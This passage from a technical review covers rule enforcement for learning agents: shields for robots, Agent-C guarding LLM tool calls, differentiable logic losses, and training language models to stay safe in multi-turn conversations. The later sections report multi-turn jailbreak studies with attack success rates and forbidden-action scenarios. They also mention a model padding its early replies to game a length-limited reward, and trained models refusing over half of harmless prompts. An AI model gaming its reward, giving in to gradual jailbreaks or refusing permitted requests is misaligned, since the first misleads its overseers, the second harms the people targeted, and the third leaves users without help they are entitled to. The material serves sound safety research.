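Suppose a charger is 20 metres away and can move at up to 0.2 metres per second. The robot can travel at 1.2 metres per second, disturbances can slow it by 0.2 metres per second, and it must arrive within 50 seconds. In the worst case it must cover 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 30 metres at 1 metre per second, which takes 30 seconds and leaves 20 to spare. The robot can follow its learned policy while b is large, and the corrections steer it to the charger as b approaches zero. If there are several targets, the program first finds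 a feasible order to visit them in, and the tightest deadline then determines the correction.

In the first test, a robot learned to monitor an area while visiting one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 time steps. It satisfied the rule 99.56% of the time during training. The second test added timed visits to two randomly moving targets, and the rate was 95.2%. Both robots earned less reward than one without the rule, because the visits took time away from monitoring.

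These rates are high for a learner that is still exploring, but they don't match the paper's claim that the method ensures satisfaction throughout training. The shortfall comes from a relaxation term, ε, that the controller uses when the robot can't move fast enough to meet the condition. Yüksel and colleagues prove that a late visit is late by at most ε/γ, but the controller sets ε during the run, so the maximum delay isn't known in advance. Unlike the reward learner, the corrections need a model of the environment. They assume that the robot can move in any direction immediately and that the developer knows the limits on speeds and disturbances.

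### Checking a language model's tool calls

A language model that calls tools has far too many states for the table-based method, but its tool calls are structured text that a program can check. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues introduced Agent-C, which does this while the model is generating a call:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts the rules refer to, such as whether the order belongs to the authenticated customer.
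3. It adds the proposed call to the trace of earlier calls. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, then checks whether any continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules.
4. If such a continuation exists, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again.
5. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error message that the model sees at its next step.

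With an open-weight model, Agent-C can rewind the generation to the start of the call. Providers of closed models don't reveal the full token probabilities that rewinding requires, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. For the small model Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, rewinding used about 360 output tokens per use of Agent-C, compared with 600 for prompting again.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace could still satisfy the rules before a call, it can still do so after any call that Agent-C allows. They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules, and utility is the share in which it also completed the task. The table gives both as percentages, first without Agent-C and then with it.

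| Model and domain | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 |

The team also wrote 17 scenarios per domain in which a user tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 29% of the retail scenarios, Qwen3-32B in 14% and GPT-5 in 4%. With Agent-C, none of the three models did.

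The perfect conformance is expected from the design if the formal rules match the written policy, so the change in utility is more informative. All three models completed more tasks within the rules, although blocking could have left them stuck. This is partly because a task completed by breaking a rule earns no utility, so blocking a call can turn a failure into a success if the agent then makes a compliant one. Agent-C did not always have higher utility than other guards. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based guard, at 38.7%, though it followed the rules in only 79.3% of tasks. Agent-C also increased Qwen3-32B's average time per ordinary task from 333 seconds without a guard to 480 seconds. These results are for models from 2025, and newer models may break fewer rules without a guard.

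### What the blocker has to know

A shield's proof covers only the environment in its model. If the water tank's valve sometimes lets in three litres per second, opening it at 93 litres can cause an overflow even though the shield works as designed. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable whenever the safety of an action depends on the state, because without a model there would be no way to determine which actions to forbid. The model can be coarse, as in Seaquest, as long as it includes everything the environment can do.

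Many rules for software agents need little modelling. Only the agent's own refund calls change the number of refunds in a session, so the automaton for the cap already contains the relevant dynamics. The labels are harder to get right. If a refund call times out but the payment still goes through, and the labelling function counts only confirmed refunds, the shield will allow one refund too many. The shop can avoid this by counting every attempt until the payment system confirms that it failed, at the risk of refusing a legitimate refund. An agent that can run arbitrary code poses a larger problem, because it might send a payment request that the labelling function doesn't recognise as a refund. Agent-C's guarantee also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data during the check.

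### Duties and half-finished work

Blocking can't enforce "log every refund eventually", because no single action breaks that rule. Agent-C's check has the same limit because, after a refund, a continuation with a log entry is possible in theory, even if the logging service is down. If the model ends the session without an entry, Agent-C records that the session ended in error, and its guarantee for complete sessions doesn't apply.

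One reply is to use the three-step logging deadline from earlier, so that the shield allows two other actions after a refund and then only logging. In Aksaray and colleagues' drone and Yüksel and colleagues' robot, the program likewise takes over as time runs out. This requires the duty to be achievable. If the logging service might fail three times in a row, no refund is safe under the strict rule, so the shield would forbid all refunds. Another reply is to leave duties to the reward. In a small version of Pac-Man, Goodall and colleagues use a shield to keep the player away from the ghost and a reward to make it collect the food.

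Stopping an agent midway can also do harm. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a faulty item, and the agent cancels the original order before a rule blocks the replacement, leaving the customer with neither. A shield that looks ahead can block the cancellation instead, provided that the rules treat a cancelled order with no replacement after a few steps as a violation, and that the model shows when a replacement may be unavailable. A guard that checks only prohibitions would allow the cancellation.

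The fallback, the action taken in place of a blocked one, needs the same care. Doing nothing is usually safe for a chat agent but not for a cart at full speed, so a shield has to choose the replacement from actions it has computed to be safe. In the case described earlier, Agent-C blocked the refund to an unauthorised PayPal account and the agent passed the customer to a human colleague, which works only if someone is available to take over.

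### Does blocking replace training?

An agent that trains behind a shield may never learn the rule. With a preemptive shield, it never tries the forbidden actions, and with a post-posed shield that passes on the reward, it can learn to rely on the corrections. If someone later runs the policy without the shield, the cart may drive over the edge. Even with the shield, the agent has no reason to avoid a forbidden action that the labelling function misses.

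The simplest solution is to keep the shield on permanently, as a shop would keep the limits in its payment system. The developer can also penalise each correction, so that the agent learns to avoid forbidden actions without carrying them out. This may reduce the agent's reward. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grids, only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties found the best path.

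Blocking also doesn't teach an agent to complete its tasks. With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both followed the rules in every retail task, but Qwen3-32B completed 53% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 80%. Agent-C leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a model that keeps proposing forbidden calls will continue to use up time and retries. A later section covers an experiment by Elkoussy and Perez that compares blocking with training on the rules.

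A shop that both blocks and penalises violations can log the blocked calls and count them per session. If the count falls during training, the agent is proposing fewer violations, at least of the kinds the shield can detect.

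## Can a rule be used directly as a differentiable loss?

A reinforcement learner can work with only a pass or fail, because it learns by comparing the outcomes of different attempts. Gradient descent relies on how a small change in each of the model's outputs would change the loss, but a small change hardly ever affects whether a temporal formula is true. Suppose a robot must always stay more than 2 metres from a person, and its distances over three steps are 5, 3 and 2.5 metres. The formula is true, and it stays true if the last distance changes to 2.4 or 2.6. The gradient is zero except when the smallest distance is exactly 2 metres, where the formula switches between true and false and the gradient is undefined.

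Researchers therefore replace the verdict with a number that changes gradually. For rules about measured quantities, this can be the margin by which a trajectory satisfies the rule. For rules about events, it can be the probability that the rule holds.

### Measuring the margin

Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2020), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, build the robustness score ρ of a signal temporal logic formula from the scores of its parts:

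| Formula | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| G φ | the smallest ρ(φ) at any step in the time window |
| F φ | the largest ρ(φ) at any step in the time window |
| φ U ψ | the largest value, over the steps t in the window, of the smaller of ρ(ψ) at t and the lowest ρ(φ) up to t |

A trajectory satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. In the example, the margins are 3, 1 and 0.5 metres, so "always more than 2 metres away" scores 0.5. If the last distance were 1.8 metres, the score would be −0.2.

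Leung and colleagues train towards a margin m using the loss max(0, m − ρ). With m = 1, the example has a loss of 0.5, which falls to zero once the robot stays at least 3 metres away. In one of their tests, a simulated robot had to spend five time steps in each of two boxes without entering a circular region. Gradient descent started from a straight line that broke the rule and found a path that satisfied it.

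### Spreading the gradient

The minimum of 3, 1 and 0.5 depends only on the 0.5. Its derivative is therefore 1 for the third step and 0 for the other two, so an update ignores the second step even though it is nearly as close to the limit. A common remedy replaces the minimum with the smooth function

−(1/β) log(e^(−βx₁) + e^(−βx₂) + … + e^(−βx_m)),

where x₁ to x_m are the margins and a larger β brings the result closer to the true minimum. The table shows how β affects the example.

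| β | Score | Share of the gradient at steps 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 5%, 36%, 59% |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0%, 8%, 92% |
| Exact minimum | 0.50 | 0%, 0%, 100% |

*STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) reports that in deep learning, developers commonly increase β during training so that the score becomes more accurate towards the end. Its software speeds up the calculation for long trajectories by processing all the steps at once.

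### When the smooth score has the wrong sign

With β = 1, the smooth score is slightly negative although the robot follows the rule. This error is at least cautious, whereas the corresponding smooth maximum, (1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βx_m)), overestimates the exact score. Suppose the robot must at some point come within 1 metre of a charger, but stays 1.1 metres away for all three steps. The exact score is −0.1, but with β = 5 the smooth score is about +0.12, which wrongly indicates success.

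*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) avoids this by replacing the smooth maximum with a weighted average. The resulting score never exceeds the exact one, so a positive score guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the rule, although some satisfying trajectories still score below zero.

*SparseMax-dSTL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a smooth score with the wrong sign can lead a planner to break a rule. The simulated vehicle had to stay out of a red zone until it reached a green one. One path cut 0.015 metres into the red zone, but its smooth score was +0.024. The vehicle then waited in the green zone for the whole time window, so 21 moments tied for the maximum, and smoothing over them raised the score by 0.1. When the planner minimised effort while keeping the smooth score at or above zero, it returned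 a path that went 0.058 metres into the red zone. Subtracting the largest possible overestimate from the score fixed the sign, and the planner's path then stayed 0.045 metres outside the red zone.

Even a score with the correct sign can give a weak gradient. In a second simulation, a robot arm briefly entered a space reserved for a person's hand and then waited nearby. As the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the share of the gradient on the moments inside the space fell from 22% to 4%, because the rest was spread over thousands of harmless moments.

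Damera and colleagues' own method, sparsemax, gives no weight to margins above a threshold θ. A margin x below θ gets a weight of (θ − x)/γ, where γ sets the amount of smoothing and θ makes the weights add up to 1. For margins of 3, 1 and 0.5 with γ = 1, θ is 1.25 and the weights are 0%, 25% and 75%. In the arm simulation, the moments inside the reserved space kept the whole gradient at every task length. A follow-up, *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026), used the zero weights to make planning up to 27 times faster.

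Sparsemax has drawbacks too. Its score was further below the exact score than the corrected smooth maximum's was, so it rejects more acceptable trajectories. It also gives the planner no warning about a moment that is just above the threshold and about to become critical. *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes an alternative that uses generalised averages, which keep some gradient on every moment and put the most on the worst violations. In Damera and colleagues' vehicle test, scores of this type always had the correct sign, but with the limit set at zero, the planner's path ran along the edge of the red zone.

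The robustness score suits robots because distances and speeds are numbers, and a differentiable physics simulation can connect the score to the robot's controls. It does not suit the refund agent's authentication rule, because the agent either authenticates a customer or doesn't, so there is no distance from compliance to measure.

### Running the automaton on probabilities

A sequence model does, however, give a probability for each possible next event. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, use these probabilities to run an automaton without choosing a single event. Let q(u) be the probability that the automaton is in state u, and p(σ) the predicted probability of event σ. The next probabilities are

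q′(u′) = Σ p(σ) q(u), summed over every state u and event σ with δ(u, σ) = u′.

The rule ¬read W auth has the states "waiting", "authenticated" and "violated". Suppose that at the first step the model predicts *auth* with probability 0.6, *read* with 0.1 and anything else with 0.3. At the second step, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, in the same order.

| | Waiting | Authenticated | Violated |
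|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| After step 2 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

At the second step, only the 0.30 in "waiting" can move. Half of it goes to "authenticated", which rises to 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.75. Another 40% goes to "violated", which rises to 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.22. "Waiting" and "authenticated" are accepting states, so the probability outside the accepting states is 0.22. The developer can use this probability as the loss, or use −log(1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.25, which falls as the probability falls.

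Both steps receive a gradient in proportion to their effect on the chance of a violation. Moving 0.1 of probability from *read* to *auth* at the first step lowers that chance by 0.10. The same change at the second step lowers it by only 0.03, because there is a 30% chance that the agent is still waiting by then.

The calculation treats the two steps as independent, which can be badly wrong for an agent that reacts to its own history. An agent might authenticate at the first step in 60% of sessions and make small talk in the rest. At the second step, it reads the order if it has authenticated and continues the small talk if it hasn't. This agent never breaks the rule, but the automaton would multiply the overall 0.6 probability of *read* at the second step by the 0.4 probability of still being in "waiting" and get a 24% chance of a violation.

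### Adding the loss to a sequence model

To account for the history, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, sample whole trajectories from the model, so that each prediction depends on the steps already sampled:

1. At each step, the program adds random noise to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, divides by a temperature and converts the result back to probabilities. This technique, Gumbel-Softmax, puts almost all the probability on one token when the temperature is low, but it remains differentiable.
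2. The program maps the tokens to events and runs the automaton on them.
3. It averages the probability of acceptance over the samples to get P, and sets the logic loss L_φ to −log P.
4. It trains the model on αL_φ + (1 − α)L_D, where L_D is the usual loss for predicting the next token in recorded trajectories.

The second loss is a per-example objective, and the first adds a term for the whole trajectory. The method works for any LTLf formula, including "eventually" rules that a shield cannot enforce.

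Ansarifard and colleagues tested it in ColourBomb, a grid with walls, bombs and several goal cells. The models learned only from recorded trajectories. A Trajectory Transformer predicts states, actions and rewards one token at a time. A Decision Transformer predicts only actions, so it needed a separately learned, differentiable model of the environment to supply the states. The safety rule, G ¬bomb, required the agent to always avoid bombs. The harder rule, G ¬bomb ∧ F goal, also required it to reach a goal. The table compares each model without the logic loss (α = 0) and with the best α the team found. Rates are fractions of runs.

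| Model and rule | Best α | Rule satisfied | Goal reached | Bomb hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Transformer, safety | 0.8 | 0.353 → 0.499 | 0.018 → 0.027 | 0.647 → 0.470 |
| Trajectory Transformer, safety and goal | 0.1 | 0.018 → 0.047 | 0.018 → 0.047 | 0.647 → 0.650 |
| Decision Transformer, safety | 0.4 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0.5 | 1 → 0 |
| Decision Transformer, safety and goal | 0.9 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 |

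The Trajectory Transformer still hit a bomb in almost half its runs under the safety rule. Under the harder rule, it reached a goal slightly more often but hit bombs no less often. The Decision Transformer's results look perfect, but it started from a policy that always hit a bomb. With the safety rule alone, it reached a goal in only half the runs and earned slightly less reward than before.

Ansarifard and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the Decision Transformer's figures differ between versions of the study. In a June 2026 preprint, they reported no improvement for that model with α at or below 0.4, but in the version published in July, they give 0.4 as the best value for the safety rule. They leave a comparison with established safe reinforcement learning methods to future work.

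The paper does not explain why the Trajectory Transformer gained so much less. One possible reason is that the rules refer only to states, which this model predicts. Training could then lower the logic loss by making the model predict fewer bombs, without making it avoid them.

### What the loss requires

The method requires every trajectory to end, so Ansarifard and colleagues add an end marker to each one, and the automaton accepts only trajectories that contain it. The developer also has to set a maximum length for the sampled trajectories, so the method cannot handle rules for runs that never end.

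DeepDFA's automaton also assumes that exactly one event happens at each step. Representing ten facts that can each be true or false may require a separate symbol for each of the 1,024 combinations, or fewer symbols if some of the facts never occur together.

The gradient must also pass through everything between the model's output and the rule. In the grid, a fixed table can convert a predicted position into "bomb" or "goal". Gradients can't pass through the replies from customers and tools in a refund agent's sessions, so the shop would need a differentiable simulation of both. A later section covers using compliance scores as rewards, which avoids this requirement.

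The labelling function must be differentiable too, and it may be a neural network. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) trains such a network without labels. The agent was given its task as an automaton, such as "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order", but was not told what these things looked like. The network predicted what was in each image, the automaton converted these predictions into a predicted reward, and training reduced the difference between the predicted and actual rewards. The agents earned more reward than agents with a recurrent network and nearly as much as agents given the correct labels.

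The learned labels can still be wrong. When the pickaxe and the door can be visited in either order, a network that confuses them still predicts every reward correctly. Such errors are called reasoning shortcuts. For tasks that only required visiting places, an average of 27 of the 3,125 possible labellings fitted the task equally well, whatever the data. The average was 6 for tasks that also had places to avoid. In the refund shop, a network that learned its labels from the rule F auth ∧ F read could swap the two events without increasing its loss. Reusing the swapped labels for ¬read W auth would then train the agent to read the order before authenticating.

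### Why a lower loss is no guarantee

The combined loss can fall while the agent breaks the rule more often. Suppose α = 0.1 and L_φ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the probability of satisfying the rule drops from about 90% to 61%. This rise adds only 0.04 to the combined loss, which still falls if L_D drops by 0.05 at the same time.

The logic loss can also fall without any change in behaviour. Suppose an agent that has not yet authenticated the customer reads the order with probability 0.60, and training reduces this to 0.51, lowering the loss for that step from 0.92 to 0.71. If the deployed agent always takes its most likely action, as the models in the ColourBomb tests did, it still reads the order every time.

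An agent with a very low logic loss can still break the rule. A loss of 0.01 corresponds to about one violation in 100 sampled trajectories, and those trajectories come from the model's own predictions or a learned simulation, which may differ from the real environment. The developer therefore still has to measure how often the finished agent breaks the rule in real sessions.

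## How are language models trained to stay safe over a whole conversation?

A program can check the refund rules by reading a log of events. A rule such as "never help a user towards serious harm, however many messages the request takes" is harder to check, because whether a reply is harmful can depend on everything the user asked earlier. Many models refuse a harmful request made in a single message but help when the user pursues the same aim over several turns.

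Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured the decline in safety in three open models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful aims, and a classifier labelled every reply. The first reply was safe 85% to 100% of the time, the sixth 38% to 61%, and the 51st 15% to 44%. In the long conversations, the simulated user's messages generally became less overtly harmful while the replies became less safe, so the latest message alone does not explain the decline. Each concession may make the next one more likely because it stays in the context. The study covers only two requests, and its single classifier may have missed harmful aims in indirectly worded messages.

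Some developers respond by training on whole conversations. Others keep single requests as training data and change the loss.

### Which reply gets the credit?

Suppose a model handles seven turns well and gives harmful help at the eighth. A single low score for the whole conversation doesn't identify which reply was at fault, which is known as the credit assignment problem. If training makes all eight replies less likely, it also discourages the seven good ones. These errors tend to cancel out over many conversations, but they slow learning. Scoring each reply separately is more precise, but it can miss an early reply that looks harmless and still leads towards harm.

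The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes an intermediate method called Turn-PPO, which treats each complete reply and the response it receives as one action and computes an advantage for each turn. A reply's credit can then include its effect on later turns.

Three other systems from 2026 use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The systems differ mainly in how they score a conversation.

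### Scoring the worst turn

In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) train models that read both images and text. Each model first imitates 12,934 conversations that the team generated and filtered. A tutor model then scores each of the trained model's replies for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, and adapts the next user message to that reply. The trained model therefore practises on conversation histories it helped create, which reduces the covariate shift described in the first section.

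The tutor's three scores become one number r_t between 0 and 1, and the reward for the conversation is

λ × (lowest r_t) + (1 − λ) × (average r_t).

With λ = 0.5, a conversation with nine perfect replies and one that scores 0 gets a reward of 0.45, while a conversation with ten replies that each score 0.9 gets 0.9. An average alone would give both conversations 0.9. However, every reply in a conversation still gets the same credit.

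For the 7-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on multi-turn tests rose from 24.7% to 64.9% for safety and from 46.5% to 72.4% for helpfulness. A conversation passed for safety if its replies averaged at least 2.8 on a scale from −3 to 3. A ten-turn conversation could therefore pass with one reply at 1 and the rest at 3, although the same team counted any reply below 2 as a failure in its analysis of when failures occur. These tests came from the same pipeline as the training data. On SafeMT, an independent test, the 3-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 42.3 to 67.0.

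The team also trained the smaller model on single turns only. Its multi-turn safety pass rate rose from 12.6% to 21.8% with imitation alone, but only to 17.1% when reinforcement learning followed. With multi-turn data, the pass rate reached 41.6% with imitation alone and 55.5% when reinforcement learning followed. Removing the reward based on the lowest and average scores lowered the pass rate by 4.5 points, as did removing the tutor's adaptive messages. Skipping the imitation stage lowered it by 31 points. The multi-turn examples therefore mattered far more than how the reward divided credit.

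### Weighting the uncertain turns

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, generated 11,270 conversations in advance, with an average of four turns. Their method, TAD-Align, samples eight attempts and has another model score each turn for safety and helpfulness. It gives more weight to turns where the safety scores vary, because the model has no settled behaviour there. If Var_t is the variance of the safety scores at turn t and m_t is their mean, then

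U_t = Var_t × e^(−m_t), and the weight is α_t = e^(U_t) / (e^(U_1) + … + e^(U_T)).

Suppose a conversation has four turns and safety scores run from −1 to 1. At three of the turns every reply scores 1, so U_t is 0. At the remaining turn half the replies score 1 and half score −1, so U_t is 1. That turn gets 48% of the weight and the others get about 17% each.

A variance of zero makes U_t zero whatever the mean is, so the factor e^(−m_t) does not deal with turns where every reply is unsafe, although Zhu and colleagues write that it does. But if all eight replies are equally unsafe, GRPO can't learn anything from comparing them at that turn anyway.

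The method starts from a constraint on average safety but replaces it with a reward. Each turn is scored as safety plus 0.1 times helpfulness, and the reward is the weighted sum of these scores. This is a fixed trade-off like those in the section on constrained learning, so it does not enforce any limit on the model.

On eight-turn SafeMT conversations, TAD-Align reduced the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-VL-7B (the share of responses that a judge rated unsafe) from 48.9% to 28.1%. The best of four earlier methods reduced it to 30.9%. In a second model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests) fell from 8.5% to 7.5% on one test and from 17.0% to 12.8% on another.

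### Rewarding only the last turn

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward only the final reply. At every turn, their model writes a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. The training conversations come from equal numbers of requests known to be harmful and requests known to be benign. Because these labels are known, a simple program can give a reward of 1 if the final decision is correct and a reply follows it, and 0 otherwise. In another version, a separate model judges the reply instead.

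The design had to prevent some ways of gaming the reward. For example, when it limited only the total length of a conversation, the model padded its replies to the easy early turns until it had no room for the difficult ones. Limiting the length of each reply stopped this.

The table shows results for the version with the simple program, before and after training. The last three rows measure the negative effects on ordinary users.

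| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five multi-turn tests | 59.9% → 90.4% | 46.1% → 93.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 10.0% → 20.4% | 7.2% → 26.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSB | 30.0% → 54.4% | 15.6% → 56.8% |
| Conversation quality out of 10, MT-Bench | 6.20 → 5.86 | 6.08 → 7.36 |

Both trained models refuse more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB, though Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest. Qwen3-8B's higher quality score comes from the three-part format, which raised the score to 7.33 before any training.

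Spreading the final reward over all turns made the model less safe and more willing to comply with all requests. That result depends on the data, because the harmful request always comes last in these conversations. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the risk can appear at any turn, and a real user can continue past the turn that a developer expected to be decisive. Ma and colleagues also replay fixed user messages in their tests, and they leave users who adapt to the model's replies as an open problem.

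XSTest and XSB measure over-refusal with single prompts, so they miss honest users whose first message sounds more harmful than it is. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether models become more helpful once such a user explains. Of 14 models, 13 ended up giving more information when the user clarified over several turns than when the user stated the same benign purpose at the start. Training a model to keep refusing under pressure could undo this effect, because honest and dishonest clarifications may look the same.

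### Changing the loss instead of the data

The first section described Li and colleagues' proof that a low training loss does not guarantee safe conversations. Their training method, TRACE, uses no conversations, only 400 harmful requests, each with a preferred safe response and a rejected one. Different conversations can lead to similar harmful answers, so training against those answers might carry over to conversations the model has never seen.

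In the preferred response, TRACE gives more weight to tokens that lead to a refusal. It compares the original model with a public copy from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse. For token j, let

r_j = log(probability under the original model) − log(probability under the copy).

A large r_j is evidence that the token belongs to a refusal. The evidence often peaks a little after the response begins, so TRACE also credits each token with what follows it, using the discounted return

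G_j = r_j + λG_(j+1).

Here is an example with made-up values of r_j and λ = 0.5, the setting in the main experiments:

| Token | Evidence r_j | Return G_j |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.15 |
| cannot | 1.0 | 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.10 |
| help | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The token "cannot" has the strongest immediate evidence, but "I" has a slightly higher return because the rest of the refusal follows from it. TRACE converts the returns into weights that average 1 within each response, so it shifts emphasis between tokens without increasing the total weight.

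The rejected response needs different treatment because suppressing all of it would also penalise harmless words, while suppressing only its exact words would leave likely substitutes available. TRACE selects up to ten positions where the model's probability for the rejected token is highest relative to its starting point. At each position, it builds a distribution from the rejected token and the model's ten most likely tokens, then trains the model away from that distribution.

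The substitutes may be harmless, since TRACE chooses them by probability, not meaning. Li and colleagues' gradient formula also shows that the loss does not always lower their scores. If the tokens in the target together hold more than half of the model's probability, as they often will, a direct step raises the substitutes' scores, though by less than if the target contained only the rejected token.

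A final term in the loss penalises large gradients, to limit how far training changes the model's other abilities.

### What has to carry over

Theorem 3.3 gives conditions under which training on single requests limits the trajectory risk R_T, the expected number of unsafe replies over T turns:

R_T ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε−Δ))] × B + L.

The terms describe positions in the conversations that occur when someone attacks the trained model:

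| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B, baseline risk | The probability that the original model would give to unsafe next tokens, added up over all risky positions |
| ρ, coverage | The share of B at positions that have a counterpart in the training data, with the same harmful aim, where training worked |
| Δ, suppression | At those counterparts, training divided the unsafe probability by at least e^Δ |
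| ε, transfer slack | Each comparison between a position and its counterpart can lose a factor of up to e^ε |
| L, leakage | The total increase in unsafe probability at positions without coverage |

For a covered position, the proof has three steps:

1. The trained model's unsafe probability in the conversation is at most e^ε times its unsafe probability at the training counterpart.
2. At the counterpart, that probability is at most e^(−Δ) times the original model's.
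3. The original model's unsafe probability at the counterpart is at most e^ε times its unsafe probability in the conversation.

Multiplying the factors gives e^(2ε−Δ). The slack ε is counted twice because the argument goes from the conversation to the training data and then back. Without leakage, the bound is below B only if there is some coverage and Δ > 2ε.

Suppose B = 0.5, ρ = 0.8 and L = 0, and training makes unsafe tokens ten times less likely at the counterparts. If each comparison loses a factor of 2, the combined factor is 2 × 2 / 10 = 0.4, and the bound is (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.26. If each comparison loses a factor of 4, the combined factor is 1.6 and the bound rises to 0.74, which is worse than B. Even if training eliminated unsafe tokens at the counterparts, the bound would be 0.1, because training has not reached a fifth of the baseline risk. Any leakage would raise all these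 bounds.

The proof also assumes that every unsafe reply contains at least one token that counts as unsafe at a risky position. Even then, a bound below B does not show that the trained model is safer than the original. B applies the original model's probabilities to the trained model's conversations, and the original model might have had different conversations. The theorem explains how the method could work, but Li and colleagues did not estimate coverage, slack or leakage, so it can't be used to predict how well the method will work.

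### From 53% to 29%

The experiments covered five open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and seven multi-turn tests. An attack counted as successful if a judge found at least one reply harmful. The mean attack success rate was about 57% for the untrained models, 52.81% with W-DOOR (an earlier token-weighting method trained on the same requests) and 28.98% with TRACE.

TRACE had the lowest rate in all 35 combinations of model and test, but some of the comparisons are weak. For the two largest models, W-DOOR ran without its token weights or the harmless examples it normally uses to preserve other abilities. The published results for the untrained Qwen-3.5-27B and Llama-3.1-8B are identical on all seven tests, which is probably an error. Leaving out Qwen-3.5-27B changes the mean rates little, to about 56% for the untrained models and 29% for TRACE. Li and colleagues also tuned TRACE's settings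 on the tests themselves, using Llama-3.1-8B.

On that model, attack success was 27.1% with the full method, 50.4% without the token weights and 34.9% without the suppression of rejected responses, so most of the gain came from the weights. Looking ahead helped only up to a point. Attack success was 43.6% with λ = 0 and 40.3% with λ = 0.9, compared with 27.1% for the full method.

Accuracy on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense fell by at most 1.23 points. Those tests do not measure over-refusal, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 5.5%. A stronger gradient penalty reduced attack success to 23.6%, but the model then refused 47.5% of the harmless prompts.

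No study has compared TRACE directly with training on conversations, but Li and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both tested Llama-3.1-8B on MHJ, a set of conversations written by people. TRACE reduced attack success from 68.0% to 22.8%. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the share of unsafe replies fell from 62.0% to 41.5% with the simple program and to 28.9% with the judge. The two teams used different judges, so these figures don't establish a ranking, but they suggest that training on single-turn data can be competitive with training on conversations if the loss is changed. With ordinary losses, single-turn training transfers badly to conversations. Hu and colleagues found this in their single-turn experiments, and five of the seven earlier methods that Li and colleagues applied to Llama-3.1-8B raised its mean attack success.

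### A lower frequency or an enforced rule?

On average, the model gave harmful help at least once in 29% of the test conversations. The rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower, because few users are trying to cause harm. But those who are can try again after a failure. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 64% of the time at a rate of 29%, compared with 92% at a rate of 57%. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests may fail every time. Results also varied widely between tests. On X-Teaming, the hardest, TRACE still had a mean attack success rate of 54%, and the rate for Qwen-3.5-9B was 77%.

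Both strategies lower the measured rate of harmful replies, but neither enforces a stated rule. Nothing in the trained models blocks a harmful reply, and "harmful" is defined only by the training labels and the judges' verdicts. Ma and colleagues found that six judges agreed only moderately on individual replies. Li and colleagues describe a case where their judge recorded a successful attack even though the model had refused.

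Ma and colleagues' format does allow enforcement to be added. When they overwrote the decision with "refuse", the reply was safe every time, even before training. A separate program could overwrite the decision whenever it detected a harmful conversation, much as a shield replaces an unsafe action. The guarantee would then depend on how reliably the program recognised harm, which is also a problem for the judges.

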